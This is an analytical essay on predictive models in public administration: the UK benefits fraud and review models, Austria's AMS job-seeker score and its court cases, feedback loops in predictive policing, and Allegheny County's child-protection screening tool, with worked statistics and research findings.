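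Members of Parliament have had trouble getting figures too. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to caseworkers for review before payment, but the reply gave none of the rates. The department had sent the Public Accounts Committee a letter on the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July 2026, and the committee published it in September, according to the listing by the Department for Work and Pensions (2026).

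### A model for reviewing existing claims

The department is now extending this approach to people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing a model to help choose which claims should get a Targeted Case Review, and that staff still made every decision. Until then, it had chosen these cases with simple rules or at random.

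The National Audit Office reports that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with 24 per cent in the random sample the department uses for its national statistics. The department replies that the reviews are meant to find larger errors, whereas the random sample counts any error above 10p. The US tax research suggests that a model predicting the size of an error would suit that purpose better than one predicting whether there is an error.

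A wrong selection could also do more harm here than in the advances system. Claimants have two weeks to send their evidence, and the department can suspend their Universal Credit if they miss the deadline. If the department counted a missed deadline as an incorrect claim, the model would learn to select people who struggle with paperwork. The random reviews could supply less selective training data, provided staff recorded why each claim was wrong and kept missed deadlines separate from false information.

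## Austria's job-seeker score: accurate forecasts of an unequal labour market

Britain's advances model learned at least partly from staff decisions, which may be wrong. Austria's public employment service avoided that problem because its score for job-seekers predicted days in work, which the service could take from employment records. The service began developing the system in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it. The score instead raised the problem of what a public body should do with a broadly correct forecast that women, older people and people in poor health will find less work.

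### Two job chances and three groups

The research company Synthesis Forschung built the system. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, by its researchers Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), describes two target variables. The short-term target is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term target is at least 180 days within two years. The system sorted people into three groups by their chances of meeting these targets. *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the support that the service planned for each group.

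| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Mostly help with their own job search, without costly vocational courses or job subsidies |
| Middle | Everyone else | Frequent contact with advisers and almost every programme |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Mainly cheaper counselling from outside organisations |

Anyone with a job offer went into the high group regardless of their score, and nobody under 25 went into the low group. People whom existing policy singled out for support could still get it whatever their score, and advisers could move a client to another group.

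AMS, the Austrian employment service, explained in an outline of the system that sending low-scoring clients to outside organisations would free up time for the middle group. Eppel and colleagues point out that this priority is unusual. Other countries have mostly used such scores to identify the people most at risk of long-term unemployment early and help them.

### How sex and care duties changed the score

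Holl and colleagues published the weights of a logistic regression for the short-term chance at the start of unemployment. The weights that apply to a person add up to z, and the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, no care duties and no health impairment. He has worked in services for most of the past four years, has not been unemployed in that time, and lives in a region with a good labour market. His z is 0.10, so his chance is 52 per cent.

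| Difference from the reference man | Weight | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |

A woman with care duties who otherwise matches the reference man has z = 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.15 = −0.19, so her chance is 45 per cent. A father with the same duties would still have a 52 per cent chance, because the system's results table included care duties only for women.

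A document published by the digital rights group epicenter.works defends the inputs on the grounds that support programmes already define their target groups by such traits, and that past employment has the most influence on the score. The weights support the second point. Having worked less than three-quarters of the past four years has a weight of −0.74, five times the weight for being a woman. The largest weight, +1.98, goes to people who were unemployed at some point in at least three of those years. Many of them are probably seasonal workers whom employers rehire. The target counts days in work, so a run of seasonal jobs can score as well as a permanent one.

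The regression only illustrates how each trait mattered. According to Eppel and colleagues, the working system grouped people with identical combinations of traits and used the success rate of earlier members as each newcomer's estimated chance of meeting the target. If 25 of 50 earlier members had met it, the estimate was 50 per cent. Of the 81,000 possible combinations, about 49,000 had no past cases. The system merged groups with fewer than ten cases into larger ones, but a rate of 50 per cent based on ten cases still has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

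### Correct records of unequal hiring

The forecasts were fairly accurate overall. Holl and colleagues report that 80 per cent of people in the high group met the short-term target and 85 per cent of those in the low group missed the long-term one. The figures for women alone were 80 and 84 per cent. These results may slightly overstate the system's accuracy, since the same cases also seem to have been used to produce the estimates. They cover people with complete records at the start of unemployment, and don't show how accurate the forecasts were for the middle group, which included most women.

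The near-equal figures for women and men mean that placement in the high or low group was about equally reliable for both. Their chances were still unequal. The system put 39 per cent of men in the high group but only 21 per cent of women.

In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, a better label could in principle have corrected some of the bias, because a second investigator may catch the first one's mistake. But if an employer turns down a mother because she has children, the record that she didn't work is correct, and a second check or a random sample would confirm it. Such an accurate record of unequal treatment is a form of historical bias.

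The weights don't measure how much employers discriminate. The weight for care duties could also reflect a shortage of nurseries or a search limited to part-time jobs. The traits in the model are also crude, with one of its three education levels covering both a school-leaving certificate and a university degree. Whatever the mix of causes, an accurate forecast has to include the effects of discrimination along with the rest.

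Removing sex from the inputs could leave women worse off. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women are looking for work, and 74 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women find it in time. A score that uses sex puts the men in the high group and the women in the middle one. A score without it gives everyone 68 per cent, so the women move into the high group and lose support, even though employers treat them no better than before.

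### When a lower score brings more help

That example illustrates the main defence against the charge that the system penalised women. Because the middle group was to get the most support, a lower score could bring a woman more help. The published weights can produce this result. A man who matches the reference man except that he works in production and was unemployed in one of the past four years has a z of 0.92 and a chance of 72 per cent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with care duties and the same record has a z of 0.63 and a chance of 65 per cent, which puts her in the middle group, with access to training.

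This would have happened often. The shares that Holl and colleagues report imply that 74 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men were in the middle group at the start of unemployment. Eppel and colleagues, who reconstructed the groups for 2014 to 2017, also found that women made up a larger share of the middle group than of the other groups.

Critics can reply that the same deduction hurts women at the lower boundary. Holl and colleagues published no weights for the long-term chance, but if being a woman with care duties again lowered the score by 0.29, a man with a 28 per cent chance would stay in the middle group, while a woman with care duties and the same record would have a 23 per cent chance and fall into the low group. At the start of unemployment, few people are near that boundary, and only 5 per cent of women are below it. But among people with complete records, the low group makes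 up 45 per cent after a year out of work and 65 per cent after two years. The deduction therefore tends to help women who have just lost a job and harm those who have been out of work for a long time.

The harm from the score would depend on what the low group lost. According to PPC Land, a trade news site that reported on the court documents, people in that group could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. That percentage is a poor measure of the value of the support, and the excluded courses may matter most to someone changing occupation. Critics also object to any use of sex as an input, which raises the question of direct discrimination.

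### Predicting an outcome and predicting who benefits

Both sides of this argument assume that the service should use people's chance of finding work to decide who gets help. But that chance doesn't show how much difference the help would make. If p₀ is a person's chance of finding work without a course and p₁ is their chance with it, the benefit of the course is p₁ − p₀. Two people with the same p₀ can benefit by very different amounts.

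Suppose a service has 100 places on a course and 400 applicants, 100 of each type below.

| Type of applicant | Chance without the course | Chance with it | Extra people in work per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work for years | 20% | 28% | 8 |
| Lacks a required licence | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| In poor health | 40% | 42% | 2 |
| Recently laid off | 75% | 77% | 2 |

If the service ranks people by risk, it gives the places to those who have been out of work for years, and 8 more people find jobs. If it ranks them by benefit, it picks those who lack a licence, and 20 more find jobs. If it chooses at random among people with middle scores, about 11 more find jobs, because the score doesn't distinguish those who lack a licence from the recently laid off. If it judges the course by how many participants later have jobs, it chooses the recently laid off. Of these, 77 find work, but 75 would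 have found it without the course.

Austria's plan rested on the belief that costly programmes did too little for people with low chances of finding work. Nobody had tested that belief until Eppel and colleagues did so for Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, although the labour ministry had promised an outside evaluation of the system's introduction in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019). Eppel and colleagues compared participants in four kinds of programme with similar unemployed people who did not take part, and looked at who had unsubsidised jobs three years later.

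One programme offers temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects. It raised the share of people in work by 5.6 percentage points in the low group, from 18.4 to 24.0 per cent, and by 4.4 points in the middle group, from 38.7 to 43.1 per cent. Eppel and colleagues suspect that the service compared only the final rates and wrongly concluded that the programme worked better for the middle group.

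Wage subsidies also did more for the low group, with a gain of 23.9 points against 18.3, although both figures are too high because employers would have hired some of these people without a subsidy. The results for training support the service's plan best, since training added 40 days of work per person over five years in the middle group and 22 in the low group. Grants for course fees had similar effects in both groups. Effects varied so much within each group that Eppel and colleagues consider three groups too coarse a guide to who benefits.

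The study's comparison would overstate the programmes' benefits if advisers had sent the most motivated clients to them. The researchers also had to approximate the groups with slightly different thresholds, and they did not evaluate the cheaper counselling planned for the low group, which the service hoped would work about as well. Still, their results show that the service could not assume costly help was wasted on people with low scores.

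Liu and colleagues argue that public bodies should judge a predictive system by its effect on people's lives instead of its accuracy. They describe a pilot in which a tool recommended programmes by their estimated benefit but caseworkers largely ignored its advice, so a better ranking doesn't help unless staff use it. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang and colleagues go further and dispute whether it is legitimate to make consequential decisions about people with systems optimised for predictive accuracy. The Austrian evidence supports a narrower objection, that an accurate forecast of employment was the wrong basis for allocating training and subsidies.

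Ranking by benefit would not remove historical bias either. If employers reject most women over 50 whatever their qualifications, a course will do little for those women, and an accurate estimate of benefit will rank them low. The service would then have to decide whether to distribute places more fairly and accept fewer people finding work overall, or to spend some of the money on changing how employers hire.

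### Strict priority when places are scarce

The rule for allocating places from a ranking also affects the gap between groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare a strict ranking, which serves one category completely before moving to the next, with a weighted rule that gives every category a fixed share. Under a strict ranking, the relative gap between two groups can become very large when places are scarce. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to be helped. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the first group is about 20 times as likely to be helped, although the absolute gap is still 39 points.

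One example uses 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than others to be in families. If there is housing for only 5 per cent of people and families get priority, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of others are housed, so refugees are about 26 per cent more likely to get housing. Reserving 70 per cent of the housing for families and 30 per cent for single adults halves that advantage to 13 per cent. Focusing on this advantage can distract from the larger problem that about 95 per cent of both groups go without housing under either rule.

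Austria planned to give the middle group almost strict priority for costly programmes. If all the places on a course went to that group by lottery, a newly unemployed woman would be about 1.3 times as likely as a newly unemployed man to get one, because 74 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men were in the group. Most people who had been out of work for two years would have no chance of a place. Reserving some places for the low group would have given them a chance without changing the score.

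### From the 2020 ban to the 2025 ruling

The legal dispute was about data protection, so the courts did not have to settle whether the plan would help the right people. According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the data protection authority issued its ban on 16 August 2020, to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority objected mainly that the law set out the service's tasks but did not expressly allow it to profile people, and that the score could amount to an automated decision, which European data protection law restricts. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, and some might simply adopt the score.

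The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the authority appealed. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling. It accepted that the employment service law gave a clear enough basis for using the data, according to a summary on gesetzefinden.at (2023). But in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice had just ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive part in a person's later decision. The lower court therefore had to examine the case again.

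On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) ruled for the employment service (AMS) a second time. PPC Land reports that the judges found that advisers had a real role. Advisers had to interview each client first, were trained in what the score left out, such as debts and housing problems, and could correct a score without the system later overwriting the change. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

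The service won the case because its advisers were free to depart from the score, but the more often they did so, the less the score could have redirected money as planned. A full national rollout might have shown how advisers behaved in practice, but it never happened. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the service had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. He ruled out reviving the system, saying that too much time had passed and that the service would now probably use AI instead of regression.

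## Predictive policing: scores that shape their own data

Austria's employment records would have shown whether a job-seeker found work, whatever score the system had given that person. Police records are different because officers discover many offences only where they patrol. If police use a forecast to choose where to patrol, it also affects which offences enter the records used to make the next forecast.

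Predictive policing uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) recounts how a Chicago police commander warned Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, not to commit any more crimes in late 2013. A forecast had put him on a list of about 400 people. Most research on feedback concerns forecasts about places, such as those of the US company PredPol.

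### Recorded crime as a stand-in for crime

Police want to know where crime will happen, but they can only train a model on recorded crime, which is therefore a proxy target. Some records begin with a call from a resident, and others with an officer who sees something on patrol. Residents who distrust the police call less often, and officers see more where they spend more time. Lum and Isaac conclude that predictive policing software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

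PredPol's published algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted crime rate in area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is the area's usual rate, and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that fades at a rate set by ω, and θ is the number of further crimes one crime is expected to lead to. The formula doesn't include race or income, but it also can't distinguish an area with more crime from one with more patrols.

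### Drug offences in Oakland

To measure how far police records misrepresent crime, researchers need data from a source other than the police. For drug use, they can use a national health survey. Lum and Isaac combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a city grid. A synthetic population is an artificial list of residents that matches the city's real demographics.

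Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the drug crimes in police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted the squares it flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all these groups, and the American Mathematical Society puts it at just over 15 per cent for white residents, slightly more than for the others.

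That disparity came from the existing records, without any feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm increasingly predicted that most crime would occur in the squares it had already flagged. Because the 20 per cent increase was assumed, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how strong it would be in Oakland.

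Lum answered several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). One was that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live is the wrong comparison. She replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. Another was that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum said she and Isaac had chosen drugs because an outside measure of drug use existed, and that their argument applied to any model using uncorrected police records. The general argument holds, but the twofold gap can't be applied to burglary, which has a victim who may call the police.

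### Two districts with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues studied where such a loop leads in the long run. They used an urn model, in which coloured balls represent recorded crimes. A town has one officer and two districts, A and B, and each day goes as follows:

1. The town draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, and a black one to B.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ, the true crime rate of that district.
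3. If the officer finds a crime, the town adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer goes there tomorrow.

Suppose λ is 10 per cent in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first find is in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A on two days out of three, and the next find is twice as likely to come from there. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, so A's share of the patrols settles, but it can settle anywhere. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, A's final share x is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1). With one ball of each colour the density is flat, so every split is equally likely. In half of all such towns, one district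 ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

When the starting record is longer, chance affects the final shares less, but any bias in the record persists. If the town starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, A's final share averages 60 per cent, and about 19 times in 20 it lies between 50 and 70 per cent. On average, the feedback neither enlarges nor corrects the old bias, so the town never learns that the districts are alike.

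### Two districts with slightly different rates

Now suppose the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. B has 52.4 per cent of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues think it should get the same share of patrols. If nA and nB are the numbers of balls, the chance that the next new ball comes from B is

nB × λB / (nA × λA + nB × λB).

When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52.4 per cent of new records. When B has 60 per cent of the balls, it supplies 62.3 per cent. B's share of new records is always larger than its share of old ones, because new records reflect both its higher crime rate and its extra patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent with probability 1.

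The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and for such similar districts it would take a very long time. Each district's count of recorded crimes (n) grows in proportion to the count multiplied by the district's crime rate (λ). So if both districts start with 10 records, and we ignore chance, nA/10 = (nB/10)^(λA/λB). B's count would have to reach about 1.8 million before B received three-quarters of the patrols. If the crime rates were 10 and 20 per cent, it would have to reach only 90.

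The drift is faster if old records drop out, because each new find then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Based on estimated drug use, the district with the most police records should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols and the district with the second most 43.3 per cent. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the district with the most records.

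### Crimes found by police and crimes reported by residents

So far every record has come from a patrol. Ensign and colleagues also let residents report crimes, which adds records from both districts wherever the officer is. They give police finds a weight w and residents' reports a weight 1 − w. If both match the true crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols, x, solves

w(λB − λA)x² − [w(λB − λA) + (1 − w)(λA + λB)]x + (1 − w)λA = 0.

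The table gives the solutions for B, whose share is 1 − x.

| Weight of police finds, w | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | B's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.99 | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the error without removing it. In the table, the error is modest at a weight of 0.5, when crimes found by police make up about a third of all records. Patrols concentrate almost entirely in one district only when they produce nearly all the records. Drug possession records may come close to that, but burglary and car theft records don't.

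The model also assumes that patrols find crime but never prevent it. If a patrol car deters burglars, residents will report fewer burglaries there and the next forecast will fall, so for some crimes the feedback could work in the opposite direction.

### Discarding some of the finds

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of what patrols find. After each find, the town draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. A district that gets 90 per cent of the patrols then loses 90 per cent of its finds, and one that gets 10 per cent loses 10 per cent. If x is again A's share of patrols, the daily chance of a new record is

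x × λA × (1 − x) in A and (1 − x) × λB × x in B.

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio λA to λB and B's share settles at the correct 52.4 per cent. A police force could instead keep everything officers find, but give each find less weight the more often they visit the district. This is the same idea as the inverse-probability weighting discussed for Rotterdam. Residents' reports don't need the filter, because they don't depend on where the officer goes.

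A police force can apply the correction to its data without changing the software. In simulations of PredPol's algorithm over a year, the corrected forecasts varied noisily around the right split. But the correction removes only the effect of the number of patrols. If officers search twice as many people per patrol in one district, they will find more crime per patrol there, and the corrected urn model will count the difference as a higher crime rate. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might not work when records don't track true crime rates, a problem Lum and Isaac found in Oakland's drug crime records.

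### The Los Angeles experiment

The Oakland studies were simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrests from a real trial. Mohler, Short and colleagues had run that trial to test whether forecasts reduce crime, and reported it in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). Brantingham and Mohler were also founders of PredPol, as The Markup (2021) noted.

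Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know who or what had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and used reported crimes instead of arrests.

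Across the three divisions, Black people made up 41 per cent of the Black, Latino and White people arrested on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Total arrests didn't differ significantly either, but arrests inside the target boxes nearly doubled on the algorithm's days. The counts below are totals for the three divisions, adjusted for North Hollywood's smaller number of algorithm days.

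| People arrested inside target boxes | Analysts' days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests, either in the boxes or across the divisions.

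The result for whole divisions is precise but is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect, because only about 6 per cent of arrests on the days it was used happened inside its boxes. The result for the boxes is more relevant but rests on few arrests. In a rough calculation from the published counts, comparing arrests within each division, the odds that an arrested person was Black were 1.35 times as high in the algorithm's boxes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial shift.

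It also compared the algorithm only with analysts. If both sent officers to neighbourhoods that police had long over-patrolled, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests make up only about 1.6 per cent of the force's contacts with the public.

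The trial's design was also poorly suited to detecting feedback, because the two methods alternated in the same divisions and crimes recorded on the algorithm's days entered the history available to both. A test for feedback would have to assign each area to a single method for months and compare how the areas' records diverged. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a large, immediate effect on who gets arrested when forecasts rely on crimes that victims report. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

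### Use and legal limits in 2025 and 2026

At least 33 British police forces have used predictive tools, 32 to forecast where crime would happen and 11 to make predictions about people, according to a February 2025 Amnesty International report described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*. In August 2025 the UK government announced a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders, and to cover anti-social behaviour as well as knife crime. It would thus include the kind of personal information that Brantingham and colleagues warned about.

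In 2025, Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to ban police from using automated systems to predict offending by individuals or groups, including predictions based on location. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated a narrower proposal to make police forces list their algorithms in the public register that holds the entry for the Universal Credit advances model. The minister, Lord Katz, opposed it, saying disclosure could compromise police tactics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). He said that forces must already comply with equality and data protection law, and are expected to monitor results by protected characteristic and withdraw tools that fall short. Police chiefs have since promised their own public register, with a first version due in autumn 2026, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline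 time*. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November, according to its *New inquiry* (2026).

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also appears not to cover maps based only on past crime reports, because it concerns predictions about individuals. The feedback research, however, is mainly about such maps.

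The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, but US federal agencies are making predictions about individuals. According to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's predictive policing coverage in September 2026, the Border Patrol runs units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

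## Child-protection screening in Pennsylvania: the score compared with human judgement

The Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with police analysts, but it had no outside measure of crime to judge either against. Child protection offers better evidence on how a score compares with human judgement. Researchers have studied one US county's decisions before and after it adopted a score, estimated what would have happened if staff had always followed it, and run a randomised trial of a similar score elsewhere.

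### From a hotline call to an investigation

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. State law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges child abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county's call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate those. An investigator visits the home and speaks to people such as teachers and relatives. In severe cases, a court then orders the child placed in foster care.

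Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the tool as a regression that scores each child in the household from 1 to 20, using county records on everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators. These include earlier reports and court, jail and birth records, but race is not an input. The screener sees only the household's highest score.

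If that score is above 17 and the household includes a child of about 16 or under, the screener sees a "high risk" label instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. When all scores are low and there are no young children, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors override these defaults "regularly", according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't directly influence their conclusions.

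### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether a court will remove the child within two years if the county investigates. Removal is a proxy target for harm and, like the refusals used in Britain's advances model, an official decision. Caseworkers and judges may leave a child in danger at home or remove one who would have been safe there.

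The labels are also selective, because the model learns from families that staff chose to investigate. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, also describes a feedback loop in which the score affects who gets investigated, and therefore whose children are removed. The audited version learned from reports made in 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed, so the loop could distort later tests of that version but not its original training.

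### Families who appear in public records

The county's data includes parents' therapy at public clinics, but probably not therapy they pay for privately. Two families with the same problems can therefore get different scores because one is poorer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) raises the related concern that the tool could disadvantage families who have asked the government for help.

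The ACLU counted how often households in the 2010–2014 reports had certain records, however old.

| Someone in the household has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

Later versions of the tool dropped some of the benefits data, but the audited version still used mental health and addiction records. Among people who matched on every other input, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with such a record scored up to three points higher. When the ACLU retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

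Some of the link between public records and risk may be real. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself leads to maltreatment. But this evidence would justify a higher score for a poor family only to the extent that its children face more danger, not because the county has more records on the family.

Showing one score per household widens the racial gap. Individual children's scores had a similar distribution for Black and other families, except at the extremes of 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33 per cent of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 per cent of others. About 15 per cent of children score 18 or more, so if siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one child with such a score. The real increase is smaller because siblings' scores are usually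 similar. Family size doesn't fully explain the gap, since Black households had higher scores than other households with the same number of children.

### Why the score alone and the score with staff give different answers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the tool's first two years in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that if the county had followed the score automatically, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. When staff made the decisions with the score, the gap was 9 points. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) confirmed the main result in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, after the county supplied corrected data.

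Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended to use the score without staff. They compared decisions before and after the county introduced the score, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the score was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports about White children. Afterwards, this gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among similar reports with the same score, the gap was 6.4 points beforehand and fell by 3.1 points.

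These results are compatible because a score with a large racial gap of its own can reduce the gap in staff decisions. Suppose staff working alone investigate 70 per cent of high-scoring reports about Black children, 40 per cent of high-scoring reports about White children, and 35 per cent of all other reports. A new default then raises the rate for high-scoring reports to 80 per cent for both groups.

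| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 | |
| High-scoring reports, all investigated if the score decides alone | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Investigated by staff alone | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Investigated by staff with the default | 53 | 44 | 9 |

The gap narrows because the default mostly adds investigations of White families whom staff would not have investigated. Black families also face more investigations than before. Something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny. Among high-scoring reports, the gap fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2 to 3.2. Missed cases, in which staff didn't investigate and a child entered foster care within six months, fell by 22 per cent for White children and 11 per cent for Black children.

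Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, and another reform in 2016 could have produced some of the change. The overall gap partly returned in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. The researchers also found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. That estimate uses abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to allow for other changes over time, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a reduction of 73 per cent, but only for investigated reports.

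The count of missed cases is also weak because it treats every removal as proof of severe maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often investigators and courts make mistakes. That is a reasonable defence of comparing one group before and after the tool was introduced, but it doesn't make removal an equally good measure of harm for both groups. An earlier evaluation commissioned by the county, which Cheng and colleagues summarise, found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy.

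### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided both problems in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county let staff see a score only for randomly chosen households. The trial covered 4,681 children. Some of the same developers built the score, which also predicted removal but did not set a default decision. Teams of about five people heard the allegation, could look at the score, and then discussed what to do.

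The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the child-protection staff had produced. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and substance exposure, into an index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifteen.

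Staff did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families overall, and were no more likely than before to investigate high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score quickly summarised a family's history, which let staff concentrate on what had changed. The model did not use any information about the new allegation.

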